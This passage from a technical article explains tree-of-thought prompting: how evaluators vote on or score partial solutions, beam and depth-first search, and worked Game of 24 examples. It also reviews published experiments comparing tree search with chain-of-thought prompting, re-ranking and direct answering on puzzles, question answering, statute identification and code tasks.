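| "Analyze each choice in detail" | Asks for reasoning before the verdict |
| "The best choice is", followed by a number | Gives the program a fixed phrase to look for |
| The original writing instruction | Tells the evaluator what the plans are for |
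| "Choice 1", "Choice 2" and so on, each with a plan | Supplies the candidates |

The program sends this prompt five times and continues from the plan with the most votes. Yao and colleagues compare this to applying self-consistency to a single step, treating the choice of the next plan as a multiple-choice question.

The tutorial prints the five votes on the handstand and astronaut plans. Plan 2 got three votes, and plans 1 and 5 got one each. All three votes for plan 2 gave as a reason that it follows one character throughout. The vote for plan 1 gave nearly the opposite reason, its variety of characters. One reply described plan 4 as slightly more detailed than similar plans, and the next said it lacked specificity. With only one vote, the choice would have depended heavily on which reply was sampled.

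Voting takes five calls here regardless of the number of candidates, while scoring takes three calls per candidate. But near-duplicates can split the votes. A vote also ranks the candidates without measuring whether any of them is good, so a program can't use it to decide when to give up on a branch.

The counting code can also miscount votes. The tutorial's version takes the last digit after the words "best choice is". If a reply ended "The best choice is 1, because it is clearer than choice 3", the program would count a vote for plan 3. One of the five printed replies continued after its verdict, though it mentioned no other number. Stopping the reply after the verdict, or reading only the first number, avoids the problem.

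### Two search procedures

The evaluator's judgements feed a search procedure, which decides what to extend next. For the Game of 24 and the writing task, Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search with a beam width b, also known as beam search:

1. Start with a list that contains only the problem.
2. Generate k next thoughts for each partial solution on the list.
3. Judge all the new partial solutions together.
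4. Keep the b best and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are T thoughts long, then write an answer from the best one.

The Game of 24 used b = 5 and T = 3. The writing task used b = 1 with a single intermediate thought, the plan. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead uses b for the number of candidates generated from each node, which is k here.

For crosswords they used depth-first search, which follows one line of thought as far as it will go:

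1. Generate k next thoughts from the current partial solution and sort them, best first.
2. Take the first untried thought. If its value is above a threshold, move to it and return to step 1.
3. If its value is at or below the threshold, prune it, which means skipping it and everything that could follow from it, and try the next thought.
4. When no thoughts are left, or the solution is T thoughts long, record any answer and return to the previous partial solution. This return is called backtracking.

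Breadth-first search never goes back to a partial solution it has discarded, so the run fails if none of the b survivors can lead to an answer, but the number of steps is fixed in advance. Depth-first search can recover from a bad choice, but it may spend a long time in a bad branch before it does, so it needs a limit on the total number of steps. It also needs an evaluator that can identify hopeless positions, so it works with scores but not with votes.

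### The puzzle 4, 9, 10 and 13, step by step

The following run uses breadth-first search with the value prompt. The model's replies are invented, and the beam width is 2 instead of 5 to keep the tables short. In the first step, the generator proposes six moves and the evaluator labels each result three times.

| Proposal | Numbers left | Three labels | Value | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | Yes |
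| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, sure, likely | 41 | Yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | sure, likely, likely | 22 | No |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | likely, likely, likely | 3 | No |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | likely, likely, impossible | 2.001 | No |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | likely, impossible, impossible | 1.002 | No |

The last row is the opening move that would have ruined a single chain of thought, but it doesn't harm the search here. The third row was a good move, since (9 − 3) × 4 = 24, but the beam kept only two. With b = 5, it would have kept the third row too, along with two hopeless positions.

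The numbers in the top row, 4, 4 and 10, are one of the eight worked examples in the value prompt, so the evaluator only has to copy the verdict given there. The puzzle illustrates the procedure but would be a poor test of it.

In the second step, the generator proposes three moves from each surviving position.

| From | Proposal | Numbers left | Three labels | Value | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
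| 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | No |
| 4, 4, 10 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 4, 40 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | No |
| 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | Yes |
| 6, 9, 13 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 13, 15 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | No |
| 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | No |

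Judging is now easy, because two numbers allow only a handful of calculations. Both remaining candidates contain 4 and 6, reached by the same two moves in opposite orders, so the whole beam covers one idea. Merging them would make room for a different candidate.

In the third step, the generator proposes 4 × 6 = 24 along with moves such as 4 + 6 = 10, and the evaluator labels the first "sure" and the others "impossible". The generator then combines the three steps into one equation:

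(10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24

A different value prompt has the model judge whether this equation uses each input exactly once and reaches 24, with "sure" and "impossible" as the only options. A few lines of ordinary code would check this more reliably, as Long's rule checker did for Sudoku.

### What pruning and backtracking contribute

Yao and colleagues used crosswords to examine the parts of a longer search. They tested 20 puzzles on a five-by-five grid, each with five clues across and five down. A thought is one word written into the grid, and later thoughts may not change letters already there, so a solution takes at most ten steps.

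The program asks GPT-4 five times for words that might fit, with a confidence level for each, and combines the replies into one sorted list. After filling in each word, it works out which letters the remaining answers must contain and asks GPT-4 whether each clue still has a possible answer. For example, if the top two rows read "tasks" and "motor", the first word down must begin with "tm", and no English word that does so fits its clue, "To heap". If GPT-4 judges any clue impossible, the program prunes that position and backtracks. The search stops after 100 steps and returns the grid with the most words filled in, or the first of these if several tie.

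The researchers then turned off pruning and backtracking one at a time. For the last row of the table, they used the answer key to pick the best grid from the full search.

| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Full search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Search without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
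| Search without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |
| Full search, best grid chosen with the answer key | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |

Backtracking made the larger difference. Without it, the search got 20% of words right, only slightly more than plain chain of thought. That version also ran for at most 20 steps, filling in the most promising clue at each step, though it could overwrite earlier words. The shorter search may explain part of the 40-point drop.

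Pruning raised the score by 18.5 points, but it also hurt the search on some puzzles. The search without pruning reached the correct grid in four of the 20 puzzles, although it returned only one of them. The full search had failed to solve three of those four in 100 steps, probably because a wrong "impossible" judgment had pruned the right path.

GPT-4 sometimes rejected words even in a correctly completed grid. Yao and colleagues give the example of "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 took for a misspelling of "agenda". Small crosswords rely on rare words like this, and asking the model again would probably get the same reply. The researchers suggest letting the model look words up.

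Under the pruning rule, one such error is enough to discard a good grid. Suppose eight clues are still open, all of them can be filled, and the evaluator wrongly rejects each one 3% of the time. It would then discard the grid in 22% of cases. A softer rule, such as pruning only after two rejections, would lose fewer good grids but explore more bad ones.

The last row of the table shows another weakness. The full search reached the solution in seven puzzles but returned it in only four, because the rule for choosing the final answer picked a different grid in the other three.

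### Whether the generator or the evaluator holds the search back

In the appendix of *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao and colleagues tested whether generating thoughts or judging them matters more. They assigned the two roles to different models and measured how many of 100 Game of 24 puzzles each combination solved.

| Generator | GPT-4 as evaluator | GPT-3.5 as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 64% |
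| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 19% |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered the score by 10 to 12 points for the evaluator and by 43 to 45 points for the generator. Princeton NLP later repeated the all-GPT-4 search and solved 69% of the puzzles instead of 74%, so the drop from changing the evaluator is close to the noise in the experiment. The drop from changing the generator is far too big to be chance.

Chen, Wang and colleagues at LMU Munich tested the same question more thoroughly with their controlled generators and evaluators. Their program knew every solution, so it could simulate an evaluator that picked a useful step with a chosen probability, from 20% to 100%, or a generator whose candidates were useful with a chosen probability, from 20% to 80%. Pairing a real model with a simulated generator or evaluator shows how well the model performs the other role.

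With artificial evaluators, the larger models were clearly better generators in the Game of 24, and their lead grew as the evaluator became more accurate. With artificial generators, models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters were almost indistinguishable as evaluators. On the Knights and Knaves puzzles, small differences appeared only when the artificial generator was right more than 20% of the time.

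The Munich researchers then used real models in both roles. They scored each method by the average share of its five answers per puzzle that were correct, so no method gained from having several tries.

| Method | Game of 24, 8B generator | Game of 24, 70B generator | Knights and Knaves, 8B generator | Knights and Knaves, 70B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 2.3% | 3.5% | 17.6% | 39.9% |
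| Chain of thought | 1.6% | 10.4% | 17.7% | 40.4% |
| Tree, 2B evaluator | 0.2% | 10.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Tree, 8B evaluator | 1.3% | 33.4% | 20.5% | 52.0% |
| Tree, 70B evaluator | 1.9% | 33.8% | 21.3% | 52.0% |

With the 70B generator, the tree search scored roughly three times as high as a chain of thought in the Game of 24, and the 8B evaluator did as well as the 70B one. With the 8B generator, the search scored slightly lower than direct answering whichever evaluator it used, though these scores are all so close to zero that their order means little. The 70B evaluator clearly could not make up for the 8B generator, which gave it too few good candidates to choose from.

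The Munich researchers conclude that the generator matters more than the evaluator, and recommend pairing a large generator with a small evaluator. But the evaluator still has to be good enough for the task. Replacing the 8B evaluator with the 2B one lowered the 70B generator's score by more than 22 points, to the level of a chain of thought. Once the evaluator is good enough, making it larger adds little.

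### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) kept the generator fixed and varied the evaluator. The generator, an open code-writing model called CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for the Spider and Bird benchmarks and short Python programs for the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

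They compared tree search with re-ranking, which samples up to five complete programs and returns the one the evaluator scores highest. Re-ranking is a stronger baseline than chain-of-thought prompting because it also uses several attempts and an evaluator. Each step in their tree search was one clause of a query or one line of Python.

To control the evaluator's accuracy, the researchers first built an artificial one with access to the right answer. With probability τ it gave a program its true score s, and otherwise it gave 1 − s, which is 0 for a perfect program. At τ = 0.8 or below, tree search did consistently worse than re-ranking. At 0.9, tree search's score rose sharply and it began to outperform re-ranking.

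A tree search probably needs a better evaluator than re-ranking does, because re-ranking makes only one choice and a tree search makes one at each step. Suppose a good candidate is always available and the program keeps only one partial solution at each of three steps. If each choice is right 80% of the time, all three are right only 51% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, all three are right 73% of the time.

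Next they measured real evaluators by asking each one whether a program was correct and using the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. This takes a single token and gives a finer scale than three labels. The table shows the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect program, in which the correct program scored higher. Guessing would get about 50%.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
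|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B, after running the program | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, after running the program | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

CodeLlama-13B judged programs no better than chance on Bird. In half of the 50 wrong judgements the researchers examined, it preferred a program that did not run. They fixed this by running each program, scoring it 0 if it failed, and showing the evaluator the output otherwise. On the database queries, this improved the evaluators more than switching from CodeLlama-13B to GPT-4 Turbo did.

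The improvement did not make tree search worthwhile. The next table gives the share of correct answers with the better-informed GPT-3.5 evaluator and with the perfect artificial one.

| Test | One program, no evaluator | Re-ranking, GPT-3.5 | Tree search, GPT-3.5 | Re-ranking, perfect evaluator | Tree search, perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 62.3% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 76.2% |
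| Bird | 16.0% | 22.3% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 39.4% | 47.6% | 51.0% | 64.1% | 73.0% |

With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, none of the differences between tree search and re-ranking was statistically significant. Even with a perfect evaluator, only the gain on Spider was significant. The GSM8K gaps look larger than they are because tree search was slow, so the researchers ran it on only 100 of the 500 problems.

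With their best evaluator on Spider, re-ranking got 28 queries right that tree search got wrong. In 17 of these, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a right one. In the other 11, the search had stopped before finding a right one. When a wrong partial program gets a high score, the search keeps building on it and rarely tries anything else.

### How the two findings fit together

The two studies compared tree search with different baselines. The Munich researchers used direct answering and a chain of thought, neither of which involves selection. Chen, White and colleagues used re-ranking, so their 90% is what a tree needs to beat another method that also has an evaluator. A search could easily beat direct answering and a chain of thought but still lose to re-ranking.

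The tasks also differ in how easy it is to judge unfinished work. Even an 8B model can do the little arithmetic needed to test three remaining numbers in the Game of 24. A partial database query is much harder to assess. In early tests by Chen, White and colleagues, the evaluators struggled with partial queries, so the program had to complete each one several times and judge the finished versions.

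Beam size also matters. In the Game of 24, the Munich search kept five positions after each step, so the evaluator only had to place one good position in the top five. In Knights and Knaves, the search chose one of two candidates each time, and a wrong choice made it fail. On those puzzles, the search with an artificial evaluator often did worse than a chain of thought and overtook it only when the evaluator was highly accurate. Chen, White and colleagues found much the same.

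The studies also tested different parts of the tree search. As the Munich researchers point out, Chen, White and colleagues used a single generator, so they could not have measured how much the generator contributes. The Munich researchers found that an 8B and a 70B model judge equally well, but both could still judge poorly. Together, the experiments suggest that a tree search needs a generator that can produce good steps and an evaluator above some threshold of accuracy, which is higher when the search keeps fewer candidates or when partial work is hard to judge.

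These evaluators are now old. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, already ranked GSM8K programs correctly 93.8% of the time, but the researchers did not use it in the full search because of its price. Current models would probably exceed 90% on many more tasks. A new experiment is needed to show whether tree search would beat re-ranking on those tasks, because stronger models also solve more problems without search.

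### Having the right answer and choosing it

The crossword search lost three solutions it had already found. *ThoughtProbe* (Wang and Xu, 2025) measured the same kind of loss on a larger scale, using Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-1.5, three small models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

Their evaluator is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state instead of its words. They trained it on GSM8K questions to distinguish step-by-step answers from direct ones. The search starts with the ten most likely opening tokens and keeps the three whose internal states the classifier scores highest. It then extends the branches by 20 tokens and prunes them, repeats this once, and completes every surviving branch to produce a pool of candidate answers.

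Wang and Xu compared several ways of choosing an answer from the pool. One takes the answer from the highest-scoring branch, and another takes a majority vote. Their own method adds up the scores of all branches that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The table gives the results on GSM8K.

| Model | Right answer in the pool | Highest-scoring branch | Majority vote | Summed scores |
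|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 85.4% | 27.8% | 39.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.7% | 11.5% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| Phi-1.5 | 84.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% | 37.4% |

For Mistral-7B, the pool contained the right answer for 85.4% of the questions, and the program chose it for 38.2%. The program therefore chose a wrong answer for more than half of the questions where the right one was in the pool. For Gemma-2-2B, that share was about three quarters.

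Choosing the single highest-scoring branch was the worst method for all three models because one inflated score can decide the outcome, just as one stray "sure" can in the Game of 24. Summing the scores did much better, but its results were within about a point and a half of a plain majority vote, ahead for two models and behind for one. The classifier's scores therefore added almost nothing to the final choice beyond what counting votes provided.

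This may be because the classifier learned to recognise step-by-step reasoning, and a wrong answer can have steps that look sound. Correct reasoning scored higher than incorrect reasoning on average, but evidently not by enough to pick out the right branch.

Some of the 85.4% will be correct by chance. These models are also weak, and Mistral-7B solved only 11.9% of the problems when it wrote out its most likely answer. The gap would probably be narrower for a model that reaches the right answer more often, because its correct branches would outnumber the mistakes.

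### Going wider or deeper

The procedures described so far fix the shape of the tree in advance. Wang and Xu tested how much that shape matters by varying the beam width and depth of their search from 1 to 6, using Phi-1.5 on GSM8K. Each branch could be at most 240 tokens long, so a deeper search judged shorter pieces more often. Accuracy rose with width and levelled off at about four. It also rose with depth, peaked at three or four steps, and then declined. The decline may occur because each extra round of judging is another chance to discard the right branch, though the 40-token pieces at depth six may also be too short to judge.

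An adaptive search uses the scores to decide the shape of the tree as it runs. At each step, the program can widen the tree by asking for another candidate at a position it has already visited, or deepen it by continuing from an existing candidate. If five plans for a passage all score badly, a sixth plan is probably a better use of the next call than a passage written from the least bad one. If one plan scores well above the others, it makes sense to continue with it.

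The tree search of Chen, White and colleagues keeps every partial program in one list, ordered by score, and always extends the highest. It goes deeper while the current branch scores best and returns to an older branch when that one scores higher. A partial program's score is the best score among the completed versions that the generator writes from it.

This approach is weakest at the start, where the scores carry the least information. On Bird, tree search scored 29.3% even with a perfect evaluator, against 32.7% for a method that repeatedly revised complete programs, although the difference was not statistically significant. In 12 of the 25 queries that only the revising method solved, the right partial query tied with its rivals and the search picked a wrong one. Such ties can occur when none of the completed versions is correct yet, so every first step scores 0, including the right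 one. A program that drew more completions whenever all the scores were 0 would avoid choosing a step before it had any evidence.

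## Accuracy compared with direct answering

The best-known evidence on whether tree-of-thought prompting improves accuracy is still a set of experiments that Yao and colleagues ran on GPT-4 between 5 and 16 May 2023. The method helped enormously on one kind of task and hardly at all on others. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are not a guide to current models, but the variation across tasks is still instructive.

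### Hard puzzles in 2023

*Tree of Thoughts* took its Game of 24 puzzles from 4nums.com, which ranks 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them. The paper used the puzzles ranked 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard. The dataset's Hugging Face page gives a human success rate of 80–90% for this part of the list, with a typical time of 10 to 15 seconds.

The direct-answering prompt showed GPT-4 five solved puzzles, such as 4, 4, 6 and 8 with the answer (4 + 8) × (6 − 4) = 24, and then a new one to solve. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same five examples and added the three calculations behind each answer. The researchers drew 100 replies per puzzle from each prompt and averaged the results, so each prompt's score gives the chance that a single reply is right.

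| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency, vote of 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answering, then up to ten corrections | 27% |
| Tree, beam width 1 | 45% |
| Tree, beam width 5 | 74% |

Chain of thought did worse than direct answering, which is unusual for an arithmetic task, possibly because the model can make an additional mistake at the end of the chain when it merges three calculations into one equation. Self-consistency gained little because it picks the most frequent answer. If only four chains in 100 are right on an average puzzle, the right answer wins the vote only when the wrong answers are scattered or the puzzle is much easier than average.

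In the corrections row, GPT-4 got feedback that it did not get in the tree search. After each wrong equation, the program told GPT-4 that the equation was wrong and asked it to reflect and try again, with all its earlier attempts in view. GPT-4 solved 27% of the puzzles within ten rounds.

A tree of width 1 returns one equation, as direct answering does, and it solved 45% of the problems. Keeping five partial solutions raised this to 74%, because one mistake by the evaluator no longer ended the search.

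### What the 74% counts

With a beam width of 5, the search ends with five candidate equations, and the score depends on how the researchers counted them. Yao and colleagues describe the 74% figure only as the success rate. The scoring script that Yao (2023) published in *tree of thought llm*, the code repository for the experiments, calculates both the average share of the five candidates that are correct and whether any of them is correct. If two of the five equations are correct, the puzzle scores 0.4 on the first measure and 1 on the second.

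The 74% is probably the share of puzzles for which at least one of the five candidates was correct. With 100 puzzles, that share is always a whole percentage, while an average over all 500 candidates usually includes a fraction, such as 73.6%. All the published scores for trees of width 5 are whole numbers: 74% for the original run, 69% for the repeat, and 64%, 31% and 19% for the runs that used GPT-3.5 in one or both roles. The score for direct answering, which is an average, is 7.3%. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers may have rounded, and the original run took place in a notebook that is not in the repository.

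If a puzzle counts as solved when any of the tree's five answers is correct, the tree had five chances at each puzzle, while direct answering had one. That explains only a small part of the gap. Five direct answers with an average success rate of 7.3% would solve at most 1 − 0.927⁵, or 32%, of the puzzles, and five chains of thought would solve at most 18%. The real figures would be lower, because some puzzles are much harder than others and extra attempts at those mostly fail. The tree of width 1 produces a single answer, so its 45% needs no adjustment for extra attempts.

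A user normally wants one answer, and neither score directly measures how often the program's top choice is correct. The program sorts its five candidates by the evaluator's labels, and the sample program in the repository prints the top one. In the Game of 24, it hardly matters whether the correct equation is ranked first, because a few lines of code can find it among the five. It would matter a great deal for a medical or legal question, where the user can't check five answers and might act on the wrong one.

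### Coherent passages in 2023

The creative writing task has no correct answer. Each of its 100 inputs is a set of four random sentences, and the model must write four paragraphs that each end with one of them. One input in Yao's repository has sentences about a Great Dane that looks like a horse, an anaconda that is a criminal mastermind, a man who has only courage and stupidity, and someone who promises for the 216th time to give up soda.

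GPT-4 graded each passage for coherence from 1 to 10, and Yao and colleagues averaged five grades per passage. The grading prompt contained only the finished passage, so a passage lost no marks for leaving out one of the four required sentences. They had found that GPT-4 included all four most of the time.

| Method | Average coherence score |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 6.19 |
| Chain of thought (a plan, then the passage) | 6.93 |
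| Tree (five plans and a vote, then five passages and a vote) | 7.56 |
| Direct answering, then repeated revision | 7.67 |
| Tree, then repeated revision | 7.91 |

The tree scored 1.37 points higher than direct answering. Writing a plan first accounted for 0.74 of those points, and sampling several plans and passages and voting on them accounted for the other 0.63. Repeated revision is a simpler method without branches, in which GPT-4 rereads its last passage and rewrites it unless it rates the passage perfectly coherent. When it started from a direct answer, this method scored slightly higher than the tree.

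GPT-4 both voted on passages during the search and graded the winners, so some of the gain in these grades may come from using the same model for both. A human comparison helps check for this bias. Several of the researchers read 100 pairs of passages, one from the tree and one from a chain of thought, in random order and without knowing which was which. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain's in 21, and found the other 38 about equally coherent. A split as uneven as 41 to 21 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

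The comparison is good evidence that the tree's passages were more coherent, but not that the intermediate plans were the cause. The tree's final passage was also chosen by a vote among five, while the chain-of-thought passage was a single sample. A vote among five passages written by ordinary chains of thought would have shown how much the vote alone contributes.

### Ordinary benchmarks in 2023

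Yao and colleagues chose the Game of 24, the writing task and the crosswords because GPT-4 did badly on them. They describe these as hard tasks that they invented to challenge the model, and say that common tasks might be too easy for GPT-4 to need a tree. This was a sensible way to find out whether search can do something that ordinary prompting can't, but it makes the headline gains a poor guide to the gains on an average question.

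"Tree of Thoughts: Deliberate Problem Solving with Large Language Models" tested its method on 100 random questions each from GSM8K, a standard benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and StrategyQA, a standard benchmark of yes-or-no questions whose answers depend on several facts that the question doesn't mention. The test used the short version of the method, which votes once on strategies and once on solutions.

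| Benchmark | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51% | 86% | 90% |
| StrategyQA | 73% | 82% | 83% |

On GSM8K, tree-of-thought prompting beat direct answering by 39 points, and chain-of-thought prompting beat it by 35. On StrategyQA, the gains were ten and nine points. Nearly all the improvement on both benchmarks came from writing out reasoning before answering.

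Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of sampling and voting, because both methods used the same prompt, which asks the model to write a strategy and then an answer. The difference is four questions out of 100 on GSM8K and one on StrategyQA, and either could easily be chance.

To explain these results, Yao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 with a chain of thought was already very good at these questions, and that on StrategyQA it lacked knowledge rather than reasoning. They recommend using GPT-4 with a tree only for problems it can't solve with a chain of thought, and trying trees on ordinary tasks only with smaller models.

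### Where written reasoning helps

Most of tree-of-thought prompting's gain over direct answering may come from written reasoning, which helps more on some questions than on others. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting gave large gains mainly on mathematics and logic, and much smaller gains on other kinds of question. On MMLU exam questions, direct answering was almost as accurate as chain of thought unless the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

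"To CoT or Not to CoT?" separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Much of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from carrying out the steps, and a program built to solve symbolic problems did that part better than the model. To answer 17 × 24 directly, a model must produce 408 in one step. If it writes 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408, each step is easy and the earlier results stay in the text. A question about the capital of Australia has no intermediate results to write down.

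Tests by Zheng and colleagues fit this pattern. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step added 13.5 points in physics but only 4.4 in chemistry, which usually requires less calculation.

Chain of thought did not help on the Game of 24, even though the task is pure arithmetic. The calculations are easy, and the difficulty lies in choosing which numbers to combine. A single chain of thought makes that choice once, without comparing alternatives. In GSM8K, by contrast, the right steps are usually clear from the wording, and the model mainly has to carry them out. A tree should therefore improve most on chain of thought when a problem has many plausible first moves and the evaluator can tell the good ones from the bad.

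Questions that depend on a single fact are a partial exception, since Gekhman and colleagues showed in tests that written reasoning can help a model recall the fact. But a tree compares ways of solving a problem, and there is little to compare when the answer is only a name or a date.

### Later tests on the same model

Few studies since then have compared direct answering, chain of thought and a tree on the same model outside puzzles. *Chain or tree?* (Tang and Wu, 2025) did so with GPT-4o mini as a baseline for its own method. It used 100 random Game of 24 puzzles and 500 questions each from Natural Questions, where a question usually needs one fact, and from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions need facts from several places. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on Indian criminal cases, where the model reads the facts and names the laws that apply.

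| Task | Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o mini | 17% | 28% | 36% |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 29.5% | 30.5% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 26.2% | 26.7% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-4o mini | 22.9% | 21.6% | 23.7% |
| Indian statutes | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Indian statutes | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
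| Indian statutes | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Indian statutes | GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 |

The question-answering rows give the share of answers that exactly match the reference answer. The statute rows give macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all the statutes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A statute's F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the cases where the statute applies and rarely names it where it doesn't.

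### Puzzles and factual questions with GPT-4o mini

On the Game of 24, tree-of-thought prompting did best, as expected. Its 19-point lead over direct answering is too large to be chance, but its lead of eight puzzles over chain of thought could be. Tang and Wu drew their puzzles at random, so many were easier than the ones given to GPT-4 in 2023, and they counted a reply as correct if it included a valid equation. Even so, GPT-4o mini solved only 36% with a tree, half of GPT-4's score on the harder puzzles. One reason may be that small models often fail to propose any useful first move, as the earlier results on generators suggest. The two studies may also have run the search differently, so the comparison is rough.

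Tree-of-thought prompting made no practical difference on the three question sets. It beat direct answering by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, or one to four questions out of 500. Chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples did no better, scoring 29.8%, 25.5% and 22.7%.

A more lenient score gives credit for answers that share words with the reference. On that measure, the tree did better than direct answering on Natural Questions (0.456 against 0.425) and 2WikiMultihopQA (0.345 against 0.316), but worse on HotpotQA (0.368 against 0.380). On both datasets where the tree beat direct answering, one of the two chain-of-thought prompts did at least as well as the tree. We would expect this from the work of Sprague and colleagues, because a model that doesn't know where a film director was born can't find out by comparing several lines of reasoning.

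Tang and Wu's own method, Matrix of Thought, retrieves relevant documents. It also uses a form of proposing, in which the prompt for each new thought includes part of the previous one and an instruction to try a completely different approach. Together, these two changes raised exact matches to 36.8% on Natural Questions and 31.8% on HotpotQA.

The researchers then removed each part in turn. Without the view of earlier thoughts, leaving essentially a tree with retrieval, the scores fell to 32.7% and 27.5%. Without retrieval, they fell to 31.8% and 27.8%, only about a point above the ordinary tree. Showing the model its earlier thoughts therefore helped much more when it also had documents. Plain retrieval followed by a direct answer scored 25.8% on Natural Questions and 25.4% on HotpotQA, slightly below direct answering without documents.

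### Choosing statutes for Indian criminal cases

Of these tests, tree-of-thought prompting lost most clearly to direct answering on identifying which statutes apply to a case. Adhikary and colleagues had legal experts label 1,623 sets of case facts from the Supreme Court of India with seven sections of the Indian Penal Code, including those on murder, rioting, cheating and cruelty to a wife. A case can fall under several sections. On the 332 test cases, models using tree-of-thought prompting scored between a fifth and two fifths of what they scored when answering directly. GPT-4's score for the section on cruelty fell from 0.66 to 0.01.

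Adhikary and colleagues suggest that the branches interpret the same legal wording differently and so reach inconsistent answers, while a chain of thought concentrates on one interpretation. That may be part of the reason for the low scores, but they are too low for it to explain them fully. With the tree, all four models scored lower than a rule that assigned all seven sections to every case without reading it would. The experts' main label is murder in 57 of the 332 test cases, so the rule would find every murder case and its murder labels would be right 17% of the time, for an F1 score of 0.29. Its average across the seven sections would be about 0.25, or higher once cases with several sections are counted properly.

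A result worse than a rule that ignores the facts usually means that something in the program went wrong. Two of the settings are possible causes:

- **Temperature.** Claude and GPT-4 ran at temperature 0, and the other two models at 0.01. If the program sampled its branches independently, the three branches from each node would have been nearly identical, and the tree would have explored one idea several times.
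- **Pruning.** The search went up to seven levels deep and dropped any branch with a normalised score below 0.4. If the scores of three sibling branches add up to 1, three equally good branches get 0.33 each, and the program discards all of them.

Neither is certain, because both depend on how the program generated and scored its branches. Either way, the test is better evidence about this implementation than about tree search in legal work. It does show how much can go wrong, since direct answering has one call and almost no settings, while this search had a depth, a branching limit, a limit per level and a threshold, all chosen on a small set of validation cases.

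The chain-of-thought scores also need care, because the models had to explain their predictions only in those runs, and the prompt template for explanations includes worked examples. A fairer comparison is with direct answering that also had examples, where DeepSeek scored 0.71, GPT-4 0.66, and Claude and Llama 0.64 each. Compared with those scores, chain of thought was nine points higher for GPT-4, two points higher for DeepSeek and Claude, and seven points lower for Llama. InLegalBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on about 1,100 of the cases, scored 0.82, higher than every prompting method.

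A correct answer from a chain of thought may also rest on bad reasoning. In one case about a fight at a hospital, GPT-4 correctly named the section on rioting but cited a scuffle as the reason. A scuffle alone would not meet the legal definition of rioting. The experts had instead marked a passage in which the accused led a group that assaulted and threatened the staff.

### Science and medicine

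In science and medicine, the available comparisons test methods related to the full tree-of-thought search, not the search itself. Li and colleagues' thought tree beat direct answering by about five points on graduate-level science questions, and the three-expert prompt gave mixed results in screening for cognitive impairment. These results don't show that branching and voting would beat a single chain of thought in either field.

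### Repairing smart contracts

Trees suit software repair better, because a fault can have several plausible fixes and a compiler can reject some of the bad ones. *Mitigating Error Propagation in Chain-of-Thought* (Zhu, Wang and Li, 2026) tested this on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Developers can't easily change a smart contract after release, so a bug can lose a lot of money before anyone replaces the contract.

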